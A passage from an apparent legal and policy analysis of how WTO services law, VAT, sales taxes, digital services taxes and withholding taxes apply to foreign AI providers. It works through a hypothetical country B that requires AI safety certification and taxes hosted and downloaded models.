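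Lawyers have criticised this holding ever since. The American Society of International Law published an analysis objecting that the holding treats a rule on how companies may supply gambling, such as a requirement to do so face to face, as a quota merely because the rule keeps remote suppliers out. Regan (2007) argues that a ban that applies equally to domestic and foreign suppliers should not count as a market access violation. Many AI safety rules would be bans of this kind. If Regan is right, a country could ban a dangerous type of model for everyone without having to justify the ban under an exception.

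The second case, *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), concerned music. China had allowed joint ventures with foreign companies to distribute sound recordings, but its rules stopped them from distributing music online. China argued that its commitment covered only CDs and similar products, since the first Chinese online music platforms appeared in the early 2000s, after the negotiations. The United States replied that, on that reading, countries would have to renegotiate their commitments with every new technology. The Appellate Body found that the words "sound recording" and "distribution" were generic enough for their meaning to change over time, and stressed that members make these commitments for an indefinite period.

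The ruling helps foreign AI providers, since "data processing" is at least as generic as "distribution". But B could distinguish it by arguing that a chatbot that writes legal memos is a new service, while selling the same song as a file is only a new way to deliver an old one. *Data-Driven Platform as Service* asks how to tell the two apart, and whether it makes sense to extend commitments automatically to each new generation of technology. No WTO panel has answered this for AI. A panel would probably find the plain API close enough to data processing, but hesitate over a model that replaces a licensed professional.

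The third dispute was about classification. China required banks to put the logo of China UnionPay, its domestic card network, on the cards they issued, and required shops' card terminals to accept UnionPay cards. Only UnionPay could clear certain card payments involving Hong Kong and Macao. The United States complained on behalf of foreign networks. China argued that its commitments on payments did not cover clearing and settlement, which were part of the networks' work. In *China – Electronic Payment Services* (2012), the panel treated authorising, clearing and settling a card payment as one integrated service, because customers buy them together, and classified it as a payment service, where China had commitments. The panel found that several of the rules discriminated against foreign networks and that the Hong Kong and Macao rule created a monopoly, but it rejected the claim that UnionPay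 had a monopoly over the whole market.

Chander notes that the panel doubted whether one can readily tell which of two descriptions is more specific, but that the panel reached much the same result by asking what the integrated service was. For the skin app, that service is diagnosis. A general-purpose assistant might also be an integrated service. If so, the lab could not split off translation to use a better commitment.

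### Country B requires a safety certificate

Suppose B bans anyone from offering a hosted AI model to customers in B unless the national safety institute has tested and certified it. The lab in A has no certificate, so B orders network operators to block its API, and the lab loses its $100,000 contract and all its others in B. The lab cannot bring a WTO case itself, so it must persuade A's government to do so. Marta Soprana, whose thesis covers AI policy and trade law, concludes that AI-specific rules come under GATS whenever they affect trade in services, which B's law plainly does.

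If B's schedule lists data processing with no limitations ("None") on market access or national treatment for cross-border supply, a panel that followed the music case would probably accept that the commitment covers hosted AI. If B had listed nothing, A could still complain that B favoured other foreign countries, but the certificate itself would be safe from challenge.

**Zero quotas.** A certificate that any lab can earn sets a standard for suppliers without limiting their number. It therefore looks like domestic regulation, although the Appellate Body declined to draw a general line between quantitative and qualitative limits. That changes if nobody can get the certificate in practice. In Chander's medical example, a country requires a licence for diagnosis but has no procedure for licensing an AI, so the requirement works as a ban. B's law would have the same effect if the institute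 had no staff to test foreign models, or if it certified only models that run on servers in B. The server requirement would bar cross-border supply completely, even though the lab could still sell through a subsidiary.

National treatment protects the lab only when B treats "like" domestic services better. The Appellate Body has said that likeness depends on whether services compete with each other, and a foreign and a domestic chatbot compete if a firm in B chooses between them on price and quality. B could answer that customers see tested and untested models as different products, but B's own law created that difference, which weakens the argument. Panels have never ruled on how the method of supply affects likeness for services. In the gambling case, the United States argued that a virtual casino is unlike a real one, but the panel did not need to decide the point.

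If foreign and domestic models count as "like" services, the outcome depends on the details of the law. Suppose the institute tests only in B's national language and charges $50,000 per model version. The rule is the same for everyone on paper, but a local lab with one model pays once, while a foreign lab that releases ten versions a year pays $500,000 and may fail a language test that has little to do with safety. Chander raises a similar concern about rules that apply only to companies above a certain size when every local firm is below it. B does have one good argument for testing foreign models closely, since a model trained on one country's data may fail in another. Chander calls this the kangaroo problem, after Volvo's system for detecting large animals, which at first failed to recognise kangaroos because of the way they jump.

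B may recognise test certificates from C's institute without recognising those from A, but it must then give A an adequate opportunity to negotiate a similar arrangement or to show that its tests are as good.

If the certificate breaches a commitment, B can still defend it as necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life or health. Another exception covers measures that enforce other lawful rules, including those on safety, fraud and privacy. The public order defence requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. In the gambling case, money laundering, organised crime, fraud and underage gambling were enough. B's defence would be stronger if it named comparable harms, such as help with fraud or with making weapons, and designed the tests to detect them. A general wish for "trustworthy AI" would be harder to defend.

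To decide whether a measure is necessary, a panel weighs the importance of the interest, how much the measure helps protect it, and how far the measure restricts trade. It then compares the measure with reasonably available alternatives. A would suggest that B accept foreign test reports, require incident reports after release, or restrict only risky uses. Chander cites German insurance law as an example, which permits automated decisions but entitles a customer to human review of a refusal. B need not have negotiated with A first. The gambling panel faulted the United States for refusing talks with Antigua, but the Appellate Body overturned that finding because talks with an uncertain outcome are not an alternative to a law.

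B's biggest problem is showing that the law contributes to safety, because it covers only hosted models. A firm in B can download an uncertified open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it for the same purposes. If the models are about equally capable, A can fairly say that the certificate diverts users and does little for safety. B could extend the law to companies that run downloaded models commercially, but it could hardly enforce it against private users running them on their own computers. B might also argue that hosted models are more capable and have far more users, which will be true in some markets.

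A measure that passes the necessity test still fails if country B applies it as arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries, or as a disguised restriction on trade. The United States lost the gambling case at this stage. The Appellate Body accepted that the three laws were necessary, but another statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. The United States could not show that the ban applied to domestic and foreign companies alike. B would have the same problem if it excused its national champion from testing during a transition period, or if it exempted open-weight models when most of its own labs publish their weights.

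**Security.** B might instead invoke the security exception, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to supplies for the military or to nuclear materials, or be taken in wartime or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long held that each country alone judges whether the exception applies, but panels have disagreed. In 2019 the first panel to decide the point, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit, ruled that a panel can check whether an emergency exists, but that the state has wide latitude in deciding what its security requires. In 2022 panels on the American steel and aluminium tariffs found that no such emergency existed. These cases concerned goods, but the exception in GATS has almost identical wording.

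A peacetime requirement that all hosted models be certified because AI is risky in general would fit the security exception badly. A ban on models from a country with which B has broken off relations would fit much better. Singling out a country therefore strengthens B's case under the security exception but weakens it under the safety exceptions.

B would probably win if its institute tests every lab's models on the same terms, for named harms, within a few months, and also covers downloaded models that companies offer to the public. It would probably lose if only local labs could get through the process. Many real laws will fall between these two cases, and trade agreements with clauses on source code and data flows may restrict B further.

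### What a ruling is worth

Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases because the United States blocks the appointment of new members. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, made the 102nd proposal to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to. The broad reading of "numerical quotas" in the gambling case is easy to see as an example.

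WTO panels still work, and a panel report becomes binding unless a party appeals. A losing country can stop a case by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear appeals. The United States did this in February 2026, after a panel ruled on its Inflation Reduction Act tax credits in a case brought by China. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed at the same meeting where it blocked new appointments to the body for the 95th time. If A won against B, B could do the same.

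Some members have closed this gap among themselves. Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between participants, who include the EU, China and Japan but not the United States. The EU can also retaliate against a country that appeals a panel report to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. In October, members were discussing whether to make panel reports final, which would prevent such appeals but also end any review of a panel's ruling. Countries can also settle. China and Türkiye have repeatedly postponed the adoption of a July panel report on electric vehicles while they negotiate.

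Even a binding ruling cannot force B to unblock the API, and the lab receives no damages for past losses. If B does not comply, A may suspend trade benefits it gives B, up to the value of the trade A loses. If 500 firms in B would each have bought a contract worth $100,000 a year, the limit would be $50 million a year. After winning its case against the United States, Antigua asked for $3.4 billion a year, and arbitrators allowed $21 million. Antigua could collect this by ignoring American copyrights and other intellectual property, because it is too small to hurt the United States with tariffs.

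B can also withdraw the commitment. GATS lets a member do this on three months' notice if it negotiates compensation with the countries that lose by it, usually by opening other sectors. The United States did this for gambling in 2007, and Public Citizen's *The WTO GATS and Gambling Policy* expected major demands for compensation to follow. Withdrawal would be the honest route for a country that wants to keep foreign models out permanently, but the compensation for closing data processing in 2026 could be large because most of the country's companies now buy something that the code covers.

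## Consumption taxes on AI subscriptions and API use

A government that only wants revenue from foreign AI can charge the same VAT it charges on furniture and phone contracts, so it has little reason to withdraw a WTO commitment. More than 170 countries have a VAT or GST.

A seller adds VAT to its prices, subtracts the VAT it has paid to its own suppliers, and sends the difference to the tax office. If a law firm in a country with a 20% rate buys $100,000 of AI services and sells $1 million of advice, it charges its clients $200,000 in tax, deducts the $20,000 it paid on its AI bill, and sends the tax office the remaining $180,000. Each business in the chain does the same, so the tax falls on the final consumer, who collects no VAT to deduct it from.

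For services sold across borders, most countries now tax consumption where the customer is. The tax office needs to know the price, the customer's country and the rate. It does not need a tariff code or a time of arrival, or to decide whether Kimi K3 is still Chinese when an American host runs it. A lab can move its computing to another country within seconds, but doing so does not change where the tax is due.

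The EU's VAT rules cover "electronically supplied services", which a 2011 regulation defines as services that are delivered over a network, essentially automated and impossible without information technology. Indonesia uses nearly the same definition in a rule of July 2026, which PwC's *VAT collection procedures for cross-border digital transactions* (2026) summarises. A chatbot subscription or API access easily meets this definition. A contract for a lab's engineers to spend three months adapting a model for a client fits it less well, though other VAT rules usually cover such work. India removed the automation condition from its definition in October 2023, so this distinction matters less there.

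### Who pays the tax office

When the customer is a consumer, the foreign provider registers with the tax office, adds the tax to its price and pays it to the office. Non-EU providers have had to do this for electronic services in the EU since 2003. They can register in one member state, file a single quarterly return there, and pay tax at the standard rate of each customer's country, which ranges from 17% in Luxembourg to 27% in Hungary. A subscription priced at $20 before tax therefore costs $23.40 in Luxembourg and $25.40 in Hungary. The provider works out where customers live from evidence such as the billing address, the IP address and the country of the bank card. A Hungarian customer would need a Luxembourg card as well as a virtual private network to get the Luxembourg rate, which would save $2 a month.

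If the subscriber pays through an app store, EU law normally treats the store as the seller. Indonesia's Directorate General of Taxes likewise makes an appointed marketplace liable for the tax instead of the company whose product it sells.

When the customer is a business, the provider usually sends an invoice without VAT. Under this system, called the reverse charge, the customer calculates the tax at its own country's rate, enters it on its return as though it were the seller, and deducts the same amount on the same return if it has the right to. Tax offices like the reverse charge because they can audit the firm that owes the tax, and the provider does not need to register for these sales.

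The provider has to know whether a customer is a registered business, and normally relies on a tax number to tell. The American cloud company DigitalOcean must add tax for customers in many places, at rates such as 10% in Australia, 14% in Egypt and 19% in Chile. According to DigitalOcean's *Tax Information by Country* (2026), registered businesses in some of these places can remove the tax from their bills by entering their VAT or GST number. In India, where the rate is 18%, a foreign provider pays the tax on sales to customers without a GST registration, while registered firms account for it themselves under the reverse charge.

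In Japan, the type of contract determines whether the seller or the buyer accounts for consumption tax. Since January 2025, OpenAI has charged the 10% tax to anyone who buys from it directly, including small businesses. Companies with a negotiated agreement, such as an enterprise contract, receive a bill without tax and account for it themselves.

### The test cases at 20%

Suppose B has a VAT of 20%, and the lab charges $100,000 before tax in both paid cases.

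| | VAT on the invoice | What the customer does | Final cost to the customer | Net tax for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted case, full deduction | $0 | Declares $20,000 and deducts $20,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Hosted case, no deduction | $0 | Declares and pays $20,000 | $120,000 | $20,000 |
| Local-server case, full deduction | $20,000 | Pays the subsidiary, then reclaims $20,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
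| Local-server case, no deduction | $20,000 | Pays the subsidiary | $120,000 | $20,000 |

A software company can normally deduct all the VAT on its purchases because it charges VAT on its sales. A hospital or bank mostly cannot, because its services are largely exempt. Without the reverse charge, a hospital in B would save $20,000 a year by buying from the lab abroad instead of from the lab's subsidiary in B. The reverse charge removes that saving. Cash flow still differs, because a software company that buys locally pays the $20,000 first and gets it back later.

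The lab's subsidiary in B must also account for VAT on whatever it pays its parent. If it pays $60,000 a year for the right to run the weights, it declares $12,000 under the reverse charge and deducts $12,000. B collects no net VAT on that payment, so the price the lab and its subsidiary agree on matters much less than it would for a customs duty.

VAT on business use of AI therefore raises little money directly. B collects its revenue when the software company sells its own products, and keeps tax on the AI itself only when the buyer is a consumer or an organisation that cannot deduct the VAT. If the software company forgets to declare its $100,000 purchase, B loses nothing in the end because the company could have deducted the tax, but if the hospital forgets, B loses $20,000.

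### Free models and free chatbots

Like a customs duty, VAT fails in the download case because the download has no price. VAT applies only to a supply made in return for something, so the lab in A has no sale to report and the firm has no purchase to declare.

B can still tax the computing used to run a free model, but it collects no VAT on the model itself. If a hospital in B replaces its $100,000 subscription with a free model on rented servers that cost $30,000 a year, its VAT bill falls from $20,000 to $6,000. If it buys the servers instead, it pays VAT on the purchase.

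Some tax authorities have argued that users of free services provide something of value in return. In 2025 Italy claimed about €1 billion in VAT from Meta, X and LinkedIn on the theory that users exchange personal data for free accounts, which would make each sign-up a barter transaction. But in 2018 the EU's VAT Committee, an advisory body of member states and the Commission, had taken the position that there is no taxable exchange when everyone gets the service on the same terms, regardless of how much data they provide.

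No tax authority appears to have made the barter claim against a free AI service yet. An ordinary free chatbot resembles a social network, since a user who types one question gets the same product as a user who types thousands. A lab that gave API customers free tokens in return for permission to train on their queries would be more exposed to the claim, because the amount of service would depend on the data. The tax authority would still have to value the queries. For open weights the argument seems hopeless, because a firm can download the model and never send the lab anything.

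### AI companies as tax collectors

Indonesia's tax office gets foreign sellers to collect its VAT by appointing them individually. Each company must charge 11% from the first day of the month after its appointment. The office appointed OpenAI in November 2025 (DJP, *Pajak Digital Capai RP44,55 Triliun, OpenAI Ditunjuk Sebagai Pemungut PPN PMSE*, 2025). It removed OpenAI from the list in April 2026, calling this an administrative adjustment and giving no reason (VietnamPlus, *Indonesia removes OpenAI from VAT collection list for digital services*, 2026). It added the AI search company Perplexity the same month, and in May it appointed seven more collectors, including the video generator Kling AI (DDTC News, 2026).

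ChatGPT may still be taxed in Indonesia despite OpenAI's removal. Subscribers who pay through an appointed app store still pay the tax there, and since November the government has also been able to collect it through banks.

Foreign sellers remitted Rp10.32 trillion (roughly $600 million) in 2025, up from Rp3.9 trillion in 2021 (DJP, *Pajak Digital Tembus Rp50,51 Triliun, PPN PMSE dan SIPP Jadi Penopang Utama*, 2026). The total since 2020 had reached Rp44.05 trillion by the end of August 2026 (Almira, *Pajak Ekonomi Digital Capai Rp57,23 Triliun, Apa Kontributor Terbesar?*, 2026). The 2025 figure is nearly half of what Andrenelli and Lopez Gonzalez estimated all governments combined gave up in customs revenue each year under the moratorium, although the two figures cover different products. DJP does not publish the share that comes from AI.

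Nigeria charges 7.5% VAT on ChatGPT subscriptions. BusinessDay's *Nigerians to pay more for ChatGPT on OpenAI's 7.5% VAT* calculates that the tax raises the monthly price of ChatGPT Plus from ₦31,500 to ₦33,862.50, and cites reports that the country has collected as much as ₦600 billion in VAT from foreign digital companies.

A seller with no office in the country can ignore such a rule more easily than a local shop can. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce another state's tax claims unless a treaty requires it. Indonesia's main threat is to cut off access to a seller that disregards its warnings, which a 2020 law allows. Large AI companies have other reasons to comply, including business customers who want valid tax invoices. At the end of April, 232 of Indonesia's 264 appointed companies were paying, a slightly larger share than in November. Some of the other 32 may have been newly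 appointed.

Indonesia has turned to customers' banks to collect VAT on purchases from foreign sellers that do not collect it themselves. Under the July rule, which PwC describes, the bank or other payment company sends details of a foreign digital purchase to a state-appointed operator, PT Jalin Pembayaran Nusantara, by the time it authorises the payment. Jalin has a day to say whether the purchase is taxable. If it is, the bank collects 11/111 of the price, the tax share of a price that already includes 11% VAT, and must pass the money on within seven days. On a $20 subscription, the tax would be $1.98. If the bank takes this out of the payment, the seller receives $18.02, while a seller appointed to collect VAT could charge $22.20 and keep $20. That gives foreign companies a reason to ask for appointment. A business customer can use the bank's statement as a tax invoice and deduct the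 VAT.

This system also gives the state a kind of record that customs law lacks for downloads. The bank's VAT document names the buyer and the seller, and the operator also receives data on domestic transfers and remittances to help it find digital purchases. Collection began on 9 November. *Pajak Digital Resmi Berlaku Hari Ini, DJP Tegaskan Transfer Uang Tak Otomatis* (Sari, 2026) reports the tax office's assurance that private transfers would not automatically attract VAT. Five days after collection began, only five banks and one financial technology company had connected, and the tax office was still trying to make the payment data fit its own systems, according to *Baru 5 Bank dan 1 Fintech Terintegrasi Sistem Pemungut PPN Digital Luar* (Simamora, 2026).

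### American sales taxes

The United States has no VAT. Most states charge a sales tax, which the seller adds to the final sale, and until 2018 a state could make a seller collect it only if the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or a warehouse. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* the Supreme Court dropped that condition by five votes to four. It accepted a South Dakota law that applied to sellers with more than $100,000 of sales, or 200 transactions, in the state each year. Nearly every state with a sales tax has since set a threshold, and these thresholds apply to foreign sellers too.

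The ruling settled who must collect the tax. Each state decides for itself whether remote software is taxable at all, and the results are uneven:

| Where the customer is | Treatment of remotely accessed software | Tax on $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Taxable, as a licence to use software; 8.875% with local taxes | $8,875 |
| Texas | Taxable if it counts as data processing; 6.25% state rate on 80% of the price | $5,000, before local taxes |
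| California | Not taxable | $0 |

These rules may not cover every AI product. Texas would probably treat API queries as data processing, which is also the category that fits them best in WTO schedules. A seller below the state's threshold, $500,000 a year in Texas, does not have to collect the tax. The customer then owes an equivalent "use tax" directly to the state, much as in a reverse charge, but small buyers often fail to pay it.

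A business generally cannot deduct sales tax on what it uses itself, which is the larger difference from VAT. The law firm in New York City bears the $8,875 and presumably passes some of it on to its clients, whose own sales may be taxed again. A state that taxes remote software therefore taxes business use of AI more heavily than most VAT countries do, even at a much lower rate.

### Why trade law seldom gets in the way

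The moratorium never covered VAT. Andrenelli and Lopez Gonzalez found that, in trade agreements, promises not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions are widely understood to allow non-discriminatory internal taxes. B could therefore charge VAT on hosted AI before March 2026, and it still can under the agreements Jose describes, in which groups of countries have renewed the promise.

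National treatment under GATS is the obligation most likely to cause trouble. If B taxes the foreign lab and its local rival at the same 20% rate, it has a good defense, even though it collects the tax from them in different ways. The reverse charge formally treats foreign suppliers differently, but it spares them from registering and leaves the customer with the same bill.

Registration thresholds are harder to defend under WTO rules. India requires foreign providers of online services to register from their first taxable sale, while a domestic service business in most states need not register until its turnover passes two million rupees. A very small foreign AI company therefore owes tax that an equally small Indian one does not. India could reply that it has no practical way to check a foreign company's turnover. A WTO case seems unlikely because the amounts are so small.

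In February 2025 President Trump raised a broader objection, telling his officials to count VAT among the foreign practices that could justify higher tariffs. The argument that VAT discriminates against American products is weak, since a German customer pays the same 19% on a German model as on an American one. The United States has a better case against digital services taxes, which fall mainly on large American companies.

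## Digital services taxes and income taxes on foreign AI providers

Countries can use VAT to tax what customers spend on AI, but taxing what a foreign lab earns is harder because most countries gave up that right in their tax treaties.

### Profit without an office

Under nearly every tax treaty, a country may tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a permanent establishment there, meaning a fixed place of business such as an office or a factory. Officials settled on this rule in the 1920s, when a company that sold a lot in a country usually needed premises there. In the hosted case, a lab with no premises in B could take in $1 billion a year from 10,000 customers there, and B would have no claim to the profit.

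Under the OECD's commentary on its model treaty, which tax offices and courts widely consult, a server can be a place of business if the company owns or leases it and does a core part of its business on it, but a website is not. A lab that ran its own machines in B without a subsidiary would therefore probably have a permanent establishment there. A lab that rented capacity from a cloud company normally would not, since it would not control the machines. Even if B could tax the profit attributed to the server, that profit might be small, because the staff who make the decisions work in A.

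In the local-server case, B can tax the subsidiary, but the amount depends on what the parent charges it. Suppose that, as in the VAT example, the subsidiary receives $100,000 and pays its parent $60,000, and that it spends another $30,000 on servers and staff. At a rate of 25%, B collects $2,500 on the remaining $10,000. If the parent charged $70,000, B would collect nothing. Tax law requires the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on, and the best comparisons are the deals between labs and cloud hosts, which are confidential.

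India and Nigeria have tried to replace the office test with a "significant economic presence" test based on local sales or users. A treaty with the lab's home country usually overrides such a test.

Another obstacle is that, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax even in the United States. A plan that about 140 countries backed in 2021 would have let the countries where customers are located tax a share of large multinationals' profits, but only for groups with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%. The treaty to carry it out never entered into force, and President Trump rejected the agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025.

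### Taxing revenue instead

Several governments did not want to wait for that treaty, and passed digital services taxes (DSTs). Their argument was that search engines and social networks earn money from local users' attention and data, even without a local office. A DST applies to revenue, so neither the company's profit nor its premises matter:

Tax = rate × (in-scope local revenue − any allowance), if the group's revenue exceeds the thresholds

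The UK's digital services tax rate is 2%. A group is liable if it has more than £500 million of worldwide revenue from the covered activities and more than £25 million of that comes from UK users, according to *DST01200*, a page in the manual of HMRC, the UK tax authority. The first £25 million of UK revenue is exempt. A business can owe the tax even if it has no UK company or permanent establishment, according to *Digital Services Tax*, a guide by the law firm Katten.

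The UK's digital services tax, set out in the *Finance Act 2020*, covers only social media services, internet search engines and online marketplaces, so it does not reach an API that answers queries. If it did, a lab with 500 British customers each paying £100,000 a year would owe 2% of the £25 million above the tax-free allowance, or £500,000. France's digital services tax covers platforms that put users in touch with one another, advertising targeted with users' data, and sales of that data. It excludes services that mainly supply their users with digital content.

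Other countries have written broader laws. Türkiye's covers sales of digital content, expressly including software and applications, and services for using that content on a device. It probably covers chatbot subscriptions and may cover API access. India had the broadest law, charging foreign companies 2% on almost anything they sold online, including services, from 2020 until it abolished the levy in August 2024.

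| | Rate | Is paid inference covered? | Tax on the $100,000 in the hosted case |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2% | No | $0 |
| France | 3% | No | $0 |
| Türkiye | 5% in 2026, 2.5% from 2027 | Probably | $5,000 in 2026 |
| India, 2020–2024 | 2% | Yes | $2,000 |

The last column assumes that the lab is above the thresholds and has used up any allowance. If B enacted a 3% DST that covered inference, it would collect $3,000.

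A loss-making lab would owe that $3,000 too, which is the main economic objection to DSTs. If the lab earned 5% on the contract, the tax would take 60% of its profit. The UK softens this with an alternative calculation for groups with very low margins, which can reduce the tax to zero for a group that loses money on a covered service. Labs can also raise prices to recover some of the tax. The UK government's *Digital Services Tax review report* notes that some groups have passed part of the cost on to customers.

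### When a chatbot is a search engine

The UK statute does not define a search engine. HMRC's *DST16200* uses the ordinary meaning, broadly an online service whose core purpose is to let users search for webpages or information across the internet.

A chatbot that answers from its weights alone does not search anything. Many chatbots now search the web when a question calls for it, but they also write code, translate and edit, so it is hard to call searching their core purpose. A product such as Perplexity, which people use mainly to search, is much closer to the definition. So are the AI answers that Google puts above its search results, since they belong to a service already in scope.

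HMRC looks at each of a group's online services separately (*DST12200*). A lab with a separate search site would therefore be more exposed to the tax than a lab that built the same search function into its general assistant. When a website shows results from someone else's search technology, HMRC would typically treat the supplier as the provider of the search engine (*DST16600*). A chatbot company that buys its results from a search company could cite this guidance, but its model reads, selects and rewrites the results, while the websites HMRC has in mind only display them.

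OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. The British digital services tax would cover revenue from showing them in Britain only if ChatGPT, or a service connected with the advertising, were a search engine, social network or marketplace. The French tax covers targeted advertising on almost any website or app, so it would cover ChatGPT advertisements shown in France if OpenAI selected them using data about the user.

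Both countries count only revenue from the services they tax towards their thresholds. A lab with £10 billion a year from subscriptions and £300 million from advertising would be below the British worldwide threshold, whereas Google passed it long ago. For now, the taxes mostly do not apply to companies whose main business is AI.

### A download, a query and a royalty

With a withholding tax, the firm in B sends part of its payment to B's tax office and the rest to the lab. In the hosted case, a 10% withholding tax on the $100,000 payment is $10,000, so the lab receives $90,000. Many contracts require the customer to cover such taxes. The firm would then have to pay $111,111 in total for the lab to receive $100,000.

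Whether B may withhold tax depends on what the payment is for. Countries commonly tax royalties, which are payments for the use of copyrights, patents or know-how, and many also tax fees for technical services. Payments for ordinary purchases from abroad are usually not taxed in the buyer's country, because they count as business profits and the seller has no permanent establishment there. Tax law therefore had to classify downloads and hosted services long before anyone sold access to AI models.

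Under the OECD commentary, a payment for software is a royalty if it buys rights in the copyright, such as the right to reproduce the program and sell copies. If the customer may only install and use the program, the payment is business profit. India's tax authorities long treated such payments as royalties, but the Supreme Court sided with the software sellers in 2021. In the download case there is no payment to tax. If the firm in B instead paid for a copy of closed weights for its own use, B usually could not tax the seller under a treaty that follows the OECD approach.

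Payments for the right to host a model are harder to classify. A large host that signs the separate agreement Moonshot requires for Kimi K3 copies the weights onto many servers but sells only answers, so either side could claim that the commentary favours it. The same doubt applies to the subsidiary's payment to its parent in the local-server case. If B treats that $60,000 as a royalty, 10% withholding raises $6,000, more than twice the tax on the subsidiary's profit. Treaties that follow the OECD model closely bar the source country from taxing royalties, but many others allow a limited rate.

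American regulations distinguish more sharply between downloading a model and using a hosted one. In January 2025 the US Treasury extended its rules on computer programs to digital content generally, and issued new rules for "cloud transactions", in which a customer gets on-demand access to hardware or digital content over a network. A download can be a transfer of copyright rights or the sale or lease of a copy, while a cloud transaction is always a service. Hosted access to a model easily fits the definition of a cloud transaction, even though the customer may think of downloading and hosted access as buying the same model.

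The classification can matter a lot when B is the United States. If the firm paid a royalty for rights it used there, the United States would by default withhold 30%, or $30,000. American law generally treats income from services as arising where the provider does the work, so if the payment is for services and the lab's staff and servers are in A, the United States withholds nothing. The Treasury has proposed a formula that would source cloud income based on where the provider's staff, equipment and intangible assets are, but most of a foreign lab's income would still arise abroad.

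The regulations define digital content as content that copyright protects, or would protect if the term had not expired or the creator had not put the work in the public domain. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, which are numbers produced by training. If it doesn't, a sale of weights may fall outside the rules on digital content, although the program supplied with them would be covered.

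Developing countries want more room to tax services. The United Nations has its own model treaty, which favours the country where the customer is. It has included a rule on technical service fees since 2017 and one on automated digital services since 2021. The second lets B tax payments for services delivered over a network with minimal human involvement, including cloud computing, at a modest rate agreed by the two countries. It would cover the hosted case almost perfectly, but few treaties include it. Without it, B must argue that an API is a technical service. The Delhi High Court rejected a similar argument about Amazon's cloud business in 2025.

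UN members are also negotiating a broader tax convention, with a separate protocol on income from cross-border services, and aim to finish in 2027. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, so the protocol may bind many countries where AI labs have customers but not the United States, where most of the leading labs are based.

### American retaliation

American companies pay most of the DSTs because of the thresholds governments set and the activities they chose to cover. In 2019 the US Trade Representative, who runs American trade policy, investigated France's tax under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows retaliation against foreign practices that the office finds unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden American commerce. The office found against France, and later against Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Türkiye and the UK. It announced 25% tariffs on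 goods from these countries but suspended them before collecting any. It dropped the dispute in 2021, when the countries agreed to withdraw their taxes once the new profit-sharing treaty was in place.

The treaty failed and the taxes stayed. In February 2025 Trump told the Trade Representative to consider reopening the cases.

Canada gave way first. Its 3% DST covered marketplaces, advertising, social media and user data, with charges going back to 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later Canada announced that it would rescind the tax, and it put the repeal into a budget bill that autumn. The talks resumed, but Trump ended them again in October, before the two countries had reached a deal, over a television advertisement that Ontario's government had paid for.

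Trump has since made several wider threats. In August 2025 he told countries with digital taxes that they risked new tariffs and restrictions on American chips. In June 2026 he threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that were planning new DSTs (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). The next month he announced an investigation of EU trade practices, this time over fines on American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

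In December 2025, the US Trade Representative's office complained that European taxes, fines and rules discriminated against American service companies, and warned of fees or restrictions on foreign services. It listed European companies that did well in the American market, reportedly including SAP, Spotify and the French AI lab Mistral, so an AI company became a possible target. A 25% fee would raise the cost of an American firm's $100,000 contract with Mistral to $125,000. It would not affect Mistral's open-weight models, which Americans can download for free.

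The threat was not a formal measure. The most recent large step under Section 301 came in late November 2026, when USTR (2026) issued findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026) reports the tariffs that would follow. The findings were not based on digital taxes, but they give the listed governments one more reason not to provoke a new case by taxing AI.

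The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force the EU or a member state into a policy choice. A tariff threat meant to make Poland abandon a planned digital services tax would be a fair example. The European Commission has up to four months to examine the case. The member states then decide by qualified majority whether there is coercion, and the EU must try to negotiate before it responds. Its options include tariffs, limits on foreign services, exclusion from public contracts and the suspension of some intellectual property rights.

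An EU response could therefore restrict American hosted AI. That would also deprive European firms of models they use every day, so threatening a restriction may be more useful to the EU than imposing one. The EU appears never to have invoked the instrument. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland, and President Macron of France called on the EU to use it, but Trump withdrew the tariff threat within days.

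### Taxes on tokens

Few governments tax AI itself, but politicians have made many proposals to do so since 2025. They usually worry about lost wages, because wage taxes fund much of government spending. The two most common proposals are a token tax, on the text a model processes or produces, and a compute tax, on the machines, electricity or calculations behind it. The choice of tax largely determines which country can tax a foreign provider.

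Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, charged as a percentage of the customer's bill, which the provider would pay to the government where the customer is. As with VAT, the provider could not avoid the tax by moving the model to servers in a low-tax country. They see this as a benefit to countries without frontier labs, which could collect revenue whenever their residents used a foreign model.

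Irwin and colleagues' tax would still raise nothing in the hosted case, because they would exempt business customers. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), whose economic model they use, explains that businesses would otherwise pass the tax on to one another, as they do with American sales taxes. The token tax would work like a retail sales tax on consumer chatbots.

Another supporter, Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, proposed the opposite, a tax on large-scale corporate use that would spare consumers. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) gives the rate as "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data. The fraction would have to be tiny, because a tax of a tenth of a cent per output token would be about 67 times K3's price of about 0.0015 cents.

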